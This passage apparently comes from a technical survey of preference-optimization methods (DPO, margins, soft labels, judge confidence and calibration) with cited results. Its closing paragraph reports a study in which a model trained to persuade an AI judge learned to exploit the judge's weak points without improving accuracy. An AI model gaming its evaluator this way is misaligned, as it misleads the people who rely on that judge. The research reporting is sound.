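Training keeps pushing the lead wider after it reaches the margin. When the lead equals the margin, the push is still 0.5, the same as in plain DPO at the start of training. Once the lead is well past the margin, a margin of $m$ has almost the same effect as a weight of $e^m$, so a margin of 0.7 works like a weight of about 2.

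The soft-label loss does have a target: it is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means $\Delta = \gamma g$. If $\Delta$ grows past that point, the gradient changes sign and training reduces $\Delta$.

### Why a flat verdict sets no limit

When people judge the pairs, some usually prefer the weaker response, and this limits the lead. If 100 people compare W with X and 62 prefer W, the average DPO loss over their judgments equals the soft-label loss with $p = 0.62$. The 38 votes for X keep the lead from growing beyond about 0.5.

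When a ranking comes from one set of scores, each pair appears once, always with the higher-scored response as the chosen one. Once the model has all four responses in the right order, doubling their implicit scores doubles the difference within every pair and lowers the loss for every pair. Weights and margins don't change this, because the data still has no pair in which the lower-scored response is chosen. β doesn't set a limit either, because a larger difference always lowers the loss further, whatever the value of β.

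The final leads therefore depend on when training stops. Suppose a developer weights each pair by its gap and trains the pairs separately until each push has dropped to 0.01. W then leads X by 2.2 and Z by 4.2. If training continues until the pushes are 0.001, the leads grow to 4.6 and 6.5. The pair of W and Z has seven times the weight of the other pair, but its lead is less than twice as large in both cases, and the ratio between the leads shrinks as training continues.

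Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, place several losses in one framework by comparing their target leads. Plain DPO is a soft-label loss with an infinite target. The variant cDPO uses the same soft label for every pair, and IPO penalises the squared distance from a fixed lead of 0.5 in implicit score. Both limit the separation without using the score gap, so they treat W against X exactly like W against Z. Distill DPO also uses a squared distance, but its target grows with the gap.

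### Gap weights and the policy gradient

Weighting all pairs by their gaps has a simple effect at the first step. With $r_i$ for the judge's score of response $i$ and $\bar r$ for the mean score, a pair that $i$ wins pushes it up by $r_i - r_j$, and a pair that it loses pushes it down by $r_j - r_i$. Both cases contribute the same term to the sum:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j) = K\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

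The mean score in the example is 0.55, so the weighted pushes are +1.4 for W, +1.0 for X, −1.0 for Y and −1.4 for Z. Without the weights, they were +3, +1, −1 and −3. The weights bring X's push closer to W's, which reflects how close their scores are.

A basic policy-gradient method makes the same update. It samples responses from the model and changes each one's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, commonly the average reward. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if two responses are independent samples from the current model, the gradient of the average reward is half the expected product of their reward gap and the difference between their log-probability gradients.

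The match holds only if the responses come from the model being trained, whereas many preference datasets use other models' answers. It also requires the lead $\Delta$ to be the same for every pair. Once the leads differ, DPO's factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ gives more weight to the pairs that the model orders badly. Zhang and colleagues present the match as a motivation for gap weights and say that it doesn't prove better rewards or convergence.

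They give an example of how that factor can mislead unweighted training. In one pair, the better solution has a reward 10 points higher, and the model already makes it very slightly more probable. In another, the reward gap is only 0.01, but the model makes the worse solution much more probable. Unweighted training pushes nearly twice as hard on the second pair, even though correcting it would add almost no reward.

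Their own weight is $1 + \lambda g/\bar g$, where $g$ is the pair's score gap, $\bar g$ is the average gap in the batch, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the running example as the whole batch, W against X has a weight of 1.23 and W against Z a weight of 2.62. The close pair therefore still counts nearly half as much as the distant one, and the first training step mixes the unweighted and gap-weighted updates.

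The experiments train models to plan routes and pack knapsacks, not to write text. One task is to collect as much reward as possible from a set of stops within a travel budget. With 100 stops, the weighted and unweighted versions scored almost the same (33.29 against 33.26). On 2,000 stops, without further training, the weighted version scored 134.6 and the unweighted version 49.0. The weighted version also did much better on large knapsack problems, though it did slightly worse on one routing task with 500 stops.

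These are large differences, but the weights may not be the only cause. In the main comparison, the team also added each pair in reverse with a weight of 1, which limits how strongly the model can favor the better response. The reward in these problems is also calculated exactly, so any gap, small or large, is a real difference and not a judge's mistake.

### Why soft labels make the choice of pairs matter less

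With soft labels, one set of implicit scores can meet the targets for every pair at once. The target lead of response $i$ over response $j$ is $\gamma(r_i - r_j)$, so all the targets are met if each implicit score equals $\gamma r_i$ plus the same constant. In the example, the target leads for adjacent pairs are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5, the target for W against Z.

Any set of pairs that connects all the responses therefore has the same optimum, provided the model is flexible enough to reach it. The full set of pairs, the best-against-rest pairs and the adjacent pairs each connect the four responses, but the best–worst pair alone leaves the scores of X and Y unconstrained. Using all six pairs instead of a smaller connected set adds no information, since a program computes all six targets from the same four scores.

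This removes the main problem with best-against-rest, which treated X and Z identically as rejected responses. With soft labels, the first pushes are +1.05 for W, −0.12 for X, −0.45 for Y and −0.47 for Z. If each score moves by its own push, W then leads X by 1.17, more than the target of 0.5, so the next step pushes X back up. At the end of training, X is 0.5 below W and 3 above Z.

At that optimum, the sampled responses have the same relative probabilities as in the best policy for the reward $\gamma r$ under DPO's original penalty. Doubling γ therefore leads to the same final model as halving β.

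The choice of pairs still affects the path training takes. With adjacent pairs, training starts by pushing X up by 0.30 and W up by only 0.12, so a short run may leave X ahead of W. The choice also affects the final result if the model can't fit all the targets, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where changing one response's probability necessarily changed another's.

The model can meet every target only if the targets for adjacent pairs add up to the target for the pair they span. Zhang and colleagues' two-way loss has finite targets too, but they equal $\log(1+\lambda g/\bar g)$ after the model's scores are multiplied by the loss's scale factor. With $\lambda = 1$, the targets for the adjacent pairs are 0.21, 0.77 and 0.21, which add up to 1.18, but the target for W against Z is 0.96. No set of scores can meet all four targets, so training settles on a compromise that depends on which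 pairs the data contains.

Soft labels can also be applied to whole lists. Sun and colleagues turn the judge's scores into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to $e^{\eta r}$, and do the same with the implicit scores. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of shares. The factor $\eta$ plays the same role as $\gamma$. With $\eta = 5$, the first pushes are +0.34, +0.11, −0.22 and −0.23, and the optimum is the same as with pairs.

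A squared-distance version is more closely linked to reinforcement learning than gap weights are. Sun and colleagues show that if the model writes new responses at every step and $\eta$ is 1, the update is the same as in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. The updates match throughout training, not just at the first step. The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which gives the leads a limit.

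*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image-generation models. It weights each image's implicit score by the image's share minus the average share. A quadratic penalty then gives each image a finite target proportional to its weight. If the method used the same shares as Sun and colleagues' list version, it would start with the same pushes but reach different final scores. W's final implicit score would be about three times X's, whereas soft labels would bring the two to 1.75 and 1.25, measured from the average. The soft-label result follows the judge's scores more closely, because the judge scored W and X almost equally.

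### Margins in practice: Llama 2 and DPO with an offset

Meta used margins in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2. Annotators rated the preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The loss subtracted a larger margin when the preference was stronger.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought this into DPO. They call the margin an offset and usually set it to the logarithm of the gap:

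$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \log g) = \log(1 + g\,e^{-\Delta})$$

The paper describes the method as requiring the chosen response to lead by more when it is much better. For gaps below 1, however, the logarithm is negative (the offset for W against X would be −2.3), so the chosen response has to lead by less than in plain DPO. Once the chosen response has a clear lead, the loss is almost proportional to the gap, as the right-hand side of the formula shows, so a logarithmic offset works much like a gap weight. The first push is 0.09 for W against X and 0.41 for W against Z, both weaker than plain DPO's 0.5.

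The team compared the offset with plain DPO on three tasks. In the two tasks with an automatic reward, they measured the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. They trained models with many values of β and counted, for each method, the models that no other model beat on both reward and distance.

| Task and model | Preference pairs | Share of the best trade-offs from the offset method |
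|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 10,000 | 57% |

The offset version's advantage over plain DPO was clearest with little data. In the toxicity task, with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half. Both methods were run with a range of β values, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain the results.

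The third task was summarising Reddit posts, and the score gaps came from human quality ratings. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts, generated at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split. The evidence for the offset is weakest on this task, which is the closest to ordinary preference training.

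Amini and colleagues also tried using the raw gap as the offset, which is what most people would call a margin. On film reviews, this still beat plain DPO, but it did worse than the logarithm, the version that works most like a weight. To reach a reward of about 0.8, the model trained with the raw gap had to move further from its starting point, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of around 1 compared with 0.4 for the logarithm.

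### Soft labels in practice: NVIDIA's reward-aware method

NVIDIA used soft labels to train Nemotron-4 340B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), plain DPO made the model "unlearn" rejected responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. The developers also saw the probabilities of both responses fall during DPO, even when the chosen response was good.

Reward-aware Preference Optimization uses the gap between two reward-model scores as the target lead. It measures the mismatch with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the soft-label loss only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. For W and X, training would stop widening the lead once it matched their small gap, and X would remain a likely answer.

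The developers first trained with DPO on 160,000 pairs. They then ran three rounds of the reward-aware method on a set of 300,000 pairs. Each round started from the previous model and used it as the reference. The table shows results on MT-Bench, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following checkable instructions).

| Benchmark | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
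| MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

These are good results for the whole procedure, but they don't show that soft labels beat plain DPO, because the new rounds started from the DPO model and used a larger dataset with looser filtering of the chosen responses. A fair test would compare these rounds with further rounds of plain DPO on the same 300,000 pairs. The MT-Bench gain is also hard to interpret, because in Sun and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, MT-Bench scores varied too much between runs to distinguish two training sets that reward-model scores clearly distinguished.

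Using reward-model gaps for every pair can also reverse a correct preference. In some of NVIDIA's pairs, a checker had established which answer was correct. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, the gap is negative and the formula sets a target that favours the wrong answer. A developer can avoid this by keeping a plain chosen/rejected label, or a fixed high target, for checked pairs.

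Geometric averaging, which Furuta and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses soft labels differently. It replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, using $p$ and $1-p$ as the weights. This multiplies the lead by $2p-1$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

A pair with $p = 0.5$ has no effect. At the first step, the push is $p - 0.5$, the same as with an ordinary soft label. But any larger $p$ has no finite target, and the push fades more slowly when $p$ is close to 0.5. Training on each of the two pairs separately until its push fell to 0.03 would put W ahead of X by 8.0 and ahead of Z by only 3.6. The method therefore pushes close pairs apart only weakly early in training, but a long run could eventually push them the furthest apart.

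### M-DPO: a weight that never reaches zero

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, use gap weights to train a language-model judge from about 3,000 labelled pairs. The model writes several judgments of each pair, with its reasoning, and the program sorts them into four levels. A correct judgment scores 2 or 1 and an incorrect one −2 or −1, with the more extreme value when the model wrote the judgment more confidently. Each correct judgment then forms a pair with each incorrect one. The team's loss, multi-level DPO or M-DPO, multiplies the pair's ordinary loss by

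$$w = \log\left(1 + e^{\alpha g}\right)$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two levels. When the gap is zero, this weight is $\log 2$, or 0.69, not zero. A developer who applied the formula to ordinary judge scores would still be training on tied pairs. In the team's own data, the smallest possible gap is 2, so that case never arises. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights run from 2.1 to 4.0, which means that the most extreme pair counts about twice as much as the least extreme.

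In the team's test, a judge trained with M-DPO on sampled judgments was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for one trained with plain DPO on the same kind of data. That is a surprisingly large difference for such mild weights. M-DPO without the sampled judgments scored 67.9%, slightly below an ordinary reward model's 68.5%. So neither part improved on the reward model by itself, but together they beat it by more than 15 points. The result needs to be replicated before anyone attributes it to the weights, and it concerns models that judge responses rather than write them.

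### Whether large or small gaps should count more

Most of these methods give more influence to pairs with large gaps. The argument is that when the gap is small, the judge may have the order wrong, and even if the order is right, moving probability from one response to the other improves the output little. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from pairing two good responses, which fits this view.

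Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for small gaps instead, because DPO barely updates the model on pairs it already orders correctly by a wide lead. They use a model already trained with DPO to compute implicit scores for every pair in a dataset, and keep the pairs where the chosen response has the smallest lead. They then train a different model on this subset.

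They tested the method on four datasets, with both reward models and DPO. Using 10% of the data, it beat five other selection methods overall and outperformed training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Keeping 10% to 15% of the data worked best.

The case for large gaps concerns the gap between the judge's scores, while Qi and colleagues measure the gap between the model's implicit scores. Both arguments favour a pair when the judge's scores differ widely but the model hasn't learned the difference, because the first gap is then large and the second can be small.

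The argument for choosing pairs with small implicit gaps has two problems. First, every pair starts DPO with a gap of zero and the same gradient weight, so the selecting model's gaps only predict which pairs will stay difficult later. Second, the rule ranks gaps by their signed value, not their size. A pair with a gap of −3, where the selecting model's ranking strongly contradicts the label, comes before one with a gap of 0.1. Some of these contradictions are the model's mistakes, but others are mislabelled pairs. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, and their argument about learning signals assumes that there are none.

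With a soft label, the push depends on both the judge gap and the model's lead, because it equals the judge's probability minus the model's. With $\gamma = 5$ and a judge gap of 0.7, the push is 0.47 when the model has no lead and 0.02 when the lead is 3. If the judge gap is only 0.1 and the lead is 3, the push is −0.33, so training narrows the lead, whereas plain DPO would still widen it.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) weights each pair by how probable the two responses are under the model being trained, rather than by the judge's scores. This is meant to make a fixed dataset behave more like fresh samples from that model. If another model wrote W and Z in a style that the model being trained almost never uses, their pair would have a low weight despite its score gap of 0.7.

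Reweighting in this way didn't solve DPO's problems in one recent test. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech generator to prefer human recordings over its own output. The error rate, measured as the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, was 3.87% before training. With β at 0.1, it rose to 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. With β at 0.01, it rose to 29.78% after DPO and 25.57% after WPO. None of the test recordings became more probable under either method. Two losses that act on the chosen and rejected responses separately kept the error rate between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings. These results come from a single speech model, but they suggest that reweighting pairs can't prevent damage from training only on the difference between two scores.

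### When the score scale is unreliable

Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect plain DPO's training data, but it can change gap weights a great deal. Suppose a second judge ranks the same responses in the same order but gives the squares of the first judge's scores: 0.81, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.04. The gap between W and X equaled the gap between Y and Z under the first judge, but is more than three times as large under the second. The first-step pushes from gap weights change from +1.4, +1.0, −1.0 and −1.4 to +1.66, +0.98, −1.22 and −1.42.

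A change of units is easier to handle. Scores from 0 to 100 would make every weight 100 times larger. With $\gamma$ still at 5, they would also make every soft label in the example nearly certain, which is effectively plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average gap in the batch.

Weighting pairs by score gap doesn't correct for a judge that uses its scale differently on different prompts. A judge might give mathematics answers anything from 0 to 1 but score nearly all essays between 0.6 and 0.8. The model would then learn mostly from mathematics, even if the essays differ just as much in quality. The developer could rescale the scores within each prompt, but that magnifies noise when all the responses are about equally good. After rescaling, four essays with scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 would have gaps as large as those in a set with real differences in quality.

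Reward models trained on best-of-N data have the same weakness. Under Pukdee and colleagues' formula, two such models could rank every response identically and still produce very different weights if they were trained with different values of N.

A developer can check the scale against independent verdicts, such as human comparisons that the judge hasn't seen. If responses that lead by 0.1 win 62% of the time and those that lead by 0.7 win 97%, then $\gamma = 5$ fits both. If the second figure is only 75%, no single $\gamma$ fits, since the small gap implies 5 and the large one about 1.6. The developer can use the measured win rates as soft labels instead, but the target leads will then no longer add up across a ranking, so the choice of pairs will affect the result again.

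## Using the judge's confidence

Pair weights and soft labels can also come from the judge's confidence. This restores the influence of pairs like the two proofs, where the score gap is small but the verdict is nearly certain. Confidence is already a probability, so it can serve directly as a soft label, but judges' confidence figures are often inaccurate.

### Where confidence figures come from

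There are four common sources:

- **Token probabilities:** the judge answers with a single letter, A or B, and the program reads the probability that the model gave to each letter.
- **Stated percentages:** the prompt asks the judge to write down how sure it is.
- **Agreement between repeated judgments:** the program asks several times, for example with the responses swapped, and counts how often the verdict stays the same.
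- **Disagreement among judges:** several separately trained reward models score each response, and the spread of their scores measures the uncertainty.

The first two need only one judgment per pair. Agreement costs more and can be coarse, since two judgments can only agree or disagree.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60%. If it is calibrated, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 75 and 55 are right, the judge is overconfident by 15 points in one group and 5 in the other, and its average calibration error is 10 points.

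To be useful, a judge's confidence needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning it is higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. A second judge might give all 200 verdicts with 75% confidence and get 150 right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't show which verdicts to trust. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a judge with no discrimination.

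Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured both properties by comparing judges' verdicts with human preferences. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated percentage | Discrimination, token probability | Discrimination, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| RewardBench | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
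| Chatbot Arena | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.477 |

The judge's stated percentages appear better calibrated than its token probabilities, but they are useless for choosing between pairs. The token probabilities are badly overconfident, but they tend to be higher when the judge is right.

A developer can repair calibration with some human labels. In the first example, the developer only needs to treat 90% as 75% and 60% as 55%. Used as soft labels, the corrected figures set target leads of 1.1 and 0.20 instead of 2.2 and 0.41. Because both targets halve, tuning β can also correct for this kind of overconfidence, but not for overconfidence that affects only some kinds of pairs.

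### Cancelling position bias

Many judges favour either the first response they read or the second. Suppose a judge would prefer W to X with 73% probability if position had no effect, but coming first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The judge then prefers W with 95% probability when W comes first and only 27% when it comes second. Querying the judge only once therefore gives either an overconfident verdict or a wrong one.

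Badshah and colleagues propose a measure called bidirectional preference entropy. The judge compares the pair in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities that W is better. It then computes the entropy of the average $\bar p$:

$$H = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

In the example, the average is 0.61 and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the pair counts as very uncertain. Ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close $\bar p$ is to 0.5, so using entropy only changes the scale.

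Averaging recovers the right verdict here, but the 61% confidence is lower than the unbiased 73%. A biased judge with a clear preference can therefore look the same as an unbiased judge with a weak one. Even so, for every judge and benchmark in the team's main comparison, the measure had lower calibration error and better discrimination than counting whether the two verdicts agree, which loses information by reducing each probability to a vote.

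SCOPE uses this measure to decide which verdicts to accept. The user sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and supplies some pairs with human labels. SCOPE then picks the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts. If it accepts 100 labelled pairs, at most nine can be wrong. With a 10% limit, the measured error rate on new pairs was 9.7% to 9.9%.

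The same filter could select training pairs. Its guarantee assumes that the new pairs come from the same population as the labelled ones, and it limits only the average error rate over all accepted pairs. The error rate on mathematics could therefore still be 20% if the rate on other subjects is low enough.

### Debaters trained on a judge's confidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a training signal. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defend different answers, and a judge that can read only the passages of the story that they quote decides which answer is right. Each copy gives an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading it.

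The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. The original model was overconfident when asked to state a probability. After fine-tuning, the best-calibrated confidence estimates came from the token probabilities of the two debaters' names, not from the percentages the model wrote. The calibration result for Qwen2.5-7B was the opposite, so a developer needs to test the calibration of the particular judge.

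To make preference pairs, one debater wrote two versions of each speech. Over two turns, this gives four complete debates and three pairs of speeches. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer. A second-turn speech's score is the judge's confidence in its side at the end of that debate. An opening speech's score is the average from the two debates that continue from it.

The judge's confidence in the debater's answer serves as a score for each speech, so the judge never compares the two speeches in a pair directly. The scores, $C_1$ and $C_2$, are converted into a soft label, $\sigma(\gamma C_1 - \gamma C_2)$. With the team's setting of $\gamma = 7$, speeches that score 0.62 and 0.58 get a soft label of 0.57. Plain DPO would treat the first as certainly better, although each score comes from only one or two debates and a different continuation could easily reverse the order. The full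 loss also has a small term that makes the better speech more probable.

The team tried three versions of the reward: the raw confidence $C$, its logarithm, and its logit, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$. With raw confidence, a gap of 0.09 counts the same anywhere on the scale. With the logarithm, a gap depends on the ratio of the two confidences, so gaps near 0, where the debater is almost certain to lose, are magnified. The logit magnifies gaps near both 0 and 1 relative to those near 0.5.

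To compare the versions fairly, the team chose $\gamma$ separately for each one, so that every version put the same total weight on the preferred speeches across the training set. Otherwise, one version might have won only because its labels gave the preferred speeches more weight on average. The table shows this method on an invented dataset of three pairs, where the matching values of $\gamma$ are 7 for raw confidence, about 0.92 for the logarithm and about 0.38 for the logit.

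| Confidence for the two speeches | Soft label, raw | Soft label, log | Soft label, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

After one round of training with each reward, the models debated each other. These are the win rates for the logarithm and the logit:

| Reward | Against the model before DPO | Against plain DPO | Against raw confidence |
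|---|---|---|---|
| Log of confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Logit of confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |

Both alternatives clearly beat plain DPO and narrowly lost to raw confidence. Plain DPO used the same judge but kept only the order of the responses, so this is good evidence for using the size of the judge's numbers. The evidence that raw confidence is better than the alternatives is weaker. In the team's tournaments, two models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and a model won if its average judge confidence over the two debates was above 50%. This rule averages raw confidence, so the scoring may have favoured that method.

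The experiment also covers only one task and one judge, and that judge both supplied the training scores and decided the winners. As a partial check on this overlap, an untrained GPT-4o also judged checkpoints of the final debater. The checkpoints' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so those debaters had not merely learned one judge's quirks. The final debater, trained on raw confidence, beat its starting point 82.5% of the time. The judge also picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often when the trained debaters argued.

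### A small model labelling pairs for a larger one

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used confidence to get more from cheap labels. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, has three steps:

- A small model learns to score responses from pairs that people have labelled, usually 30% of the dataset.
- It labels the other 70%, and the difference between its two scores gives a probability $p$ that its verdict is right.
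- A larger model trains on those pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by $2p-1$.

If $p$ is the judge's confidence in its verdict, a weight of $2p - 1$ gives a pair no weight at 50% confidence and a weight of 0.9 at 95%. At the first training step, this weight has the same effect as a soft label of $p$, but unlike the soft label, it doesn't limit how strongly the model can end up favoring the preferred response. Because this judge's $p$ is computed from the difference between its two scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, it carries the same information as that difference.

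The small models had 125 million or 500 million parameters. The team measured how often a separate reward model gave the trained model's answer a higher score than the answer from the same model before preference training. The table averages results across three versions of a dialogue dataset, one with prompts about harmlessness, one with prompts about helpfulness, and one with both.

| Training labels | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
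|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small model's labels, unweighted | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Small model's labels, most confident 30% only | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Small model's labels, weighted by confidence | 71.8% | 72.7% |

On these figures, discarding most of the data improves results, though less than weighting it does. The size of the benefit is doubtful, however, because the paper has two sets of results for human labels on the combined dataset. They differ by 7 points for OPT-1.3B (64.4% and 71.5%) and by 9 for Qwen2.5-7B (61.8% and 71.1%). With the higher figure for OPT-1.3B, human labels beat the weighted method, which scored 69.9% on that dataset.

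The team also tried a weight of $p$, which varies only between 0.5 and 1, instead of $2p-1$. With this weight, the Qwen model scored 69.4%, almost 9 points more than with unweighted labels. Such a mild change in the weights seems unlikely to produce that gain by itself. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The main experiments compare the method with an earlier one by Tao and Li, which also uses a small model's labels but doesn't weight them. With DPO, the weighted method had average scores of 60.3% for OPT-13B and 75.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 57.9% and 74.8% for Tao and Li's method and 58.4% and 73.7% for human labels. But Tao and Li's small model also learns differently and labels less accurately, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

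The test is a weak measure of label quality, because nearly random labels did as well on it as human ones. On the combined dialogue dataset, the small Qwen model trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with human labels only 52.6% of the time. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% when trained on the small model's labels, compared with 78.8% when trained on human labels. The scores may also have different baselines, because each method first fine-tuned the larger model on the responses its own labels had marked as chosen.

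Afzali and colleagues report that the method beats training on a fully human-labelled dataset with far fewer human labels. With 20% of the human labels, it scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for full human labelling, a difference too small to show which is better. With 30%, it averaged 2.4 points more than full human labelling for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 points more for Qwen2.5-7B. It is safer to conclude that the small model's labels were good enough to replace most human labels on this measure.

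### Estimating reliability without asking the judge

An older method takes its uncertainty from an ensemble of reward models. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, first adapted a standard idea from reinforcement learning, which is to subtract each response's uncertainty from its reward. In DPO, this adds a term to the chosen response's lead:

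$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta + u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})$$

Uncertainty about the chosen response weakens the training update, and uncertainty about the rejected one strengthens it. If both are equally uncertain, the uncertainty terms cancel and the loss is the same as in standard DPO, even when the ensemble gives no reliable indication of which response is better.

Their preferred version avoids this by multiplying each implicit score by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. At first, this strengthens updates on uncertain pairs, although the stated aim is to weaken them. If the factor is 2 for both responses, the first update has a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The weight falls below plain DPO's only once the chosen response's implicit score, before multiplication, leads by more than 0.88. The factor works like a higher β for uncertain pairs, so it limits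 how far training eventually separates the two responses. The team reports better overall results than plain DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, need no confidence figures at all. They infer each label's reliability from whether the model in training agrees with it. Let $m$ measure this agreement, from −1 (the model confidently contradicts the label) to 1 (it confidently agrees). The method gives the label a probability of

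$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right) m$$

A reliability $w$ of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses its label.

Training starts with ordinary DPO. The program then measures each pair's lead in units of the typical spread across the dataset and lowers $w$ for pairs the model contradicts by more than a set amount. All other pairs keep $w = 1$. With the setting the team used for language models, contradictions of 1, 2 and 3 units lower $w$ to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.60 on the first pass. Training continues with these values, which the program updates as the model changes.

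To test the method, the team reversed a randomly chosen share of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives win rates against plain DPO on the original labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs. The variant rDPO corrects for the overall share of wrong labels, a figure the team supplied. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, puts some weight on the reversed label of every pair.

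| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

In the first row, the win rate falls by more than 15 points when 30% of labels are wrong, which is why developers try to reduce label noise. The reliability weights prevent this loss.

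The improvement doesn't seem to come from finding the wrong labels, however. The method flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did just as well while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Both methods also beat plain DPO on data without deliberately reversed labels. That may be because UltraFeedback's own labels contain some errors, but another likely explanation is that both methods stop the model from separating the responses in a pair too far.

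### When the judge is confidently wrong

Weighting by confidence assumes that the judge's mistakes are mostly on pairs where its confidence is low. Suppose a judge correctly picks the better answer on 90% of pairs, each with 70% confidence, but wrongly picks the longer answer on the other 10%, each with 99% confidence. With weights of $2p-1$, the wrong pairs get 21% of the total weight, about twice their share of the data. With soft labels, the target lead is 4.6 for the wrong pairs and 0.85 for the right ones.

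Luo and colleagues' method can also miss such mistakes, because the initial DPO run learns any consistent error, so its preferences match the wrong labels. In simulations where they tied the wrong labels to a feature unrelated to true quality, reliability weights reduced the overall error in the learned preferences by about a fifth, but mostly by improving their scale. The error in their direction fell only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 when all the labels were correct.

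A model trained to convince a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's weak points. Arnesen and colleagues trained a second kind of model, which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training raised the share of cases in which it convinced the judge from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no better at picking the right answer. The model's success also carried over poorly to GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.51 between the two judges, compared with 0.98 for the debaters. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The judge was well calibrated on arguments by people and GPT-4, but it may not be on arguments from a model trained to convince it.

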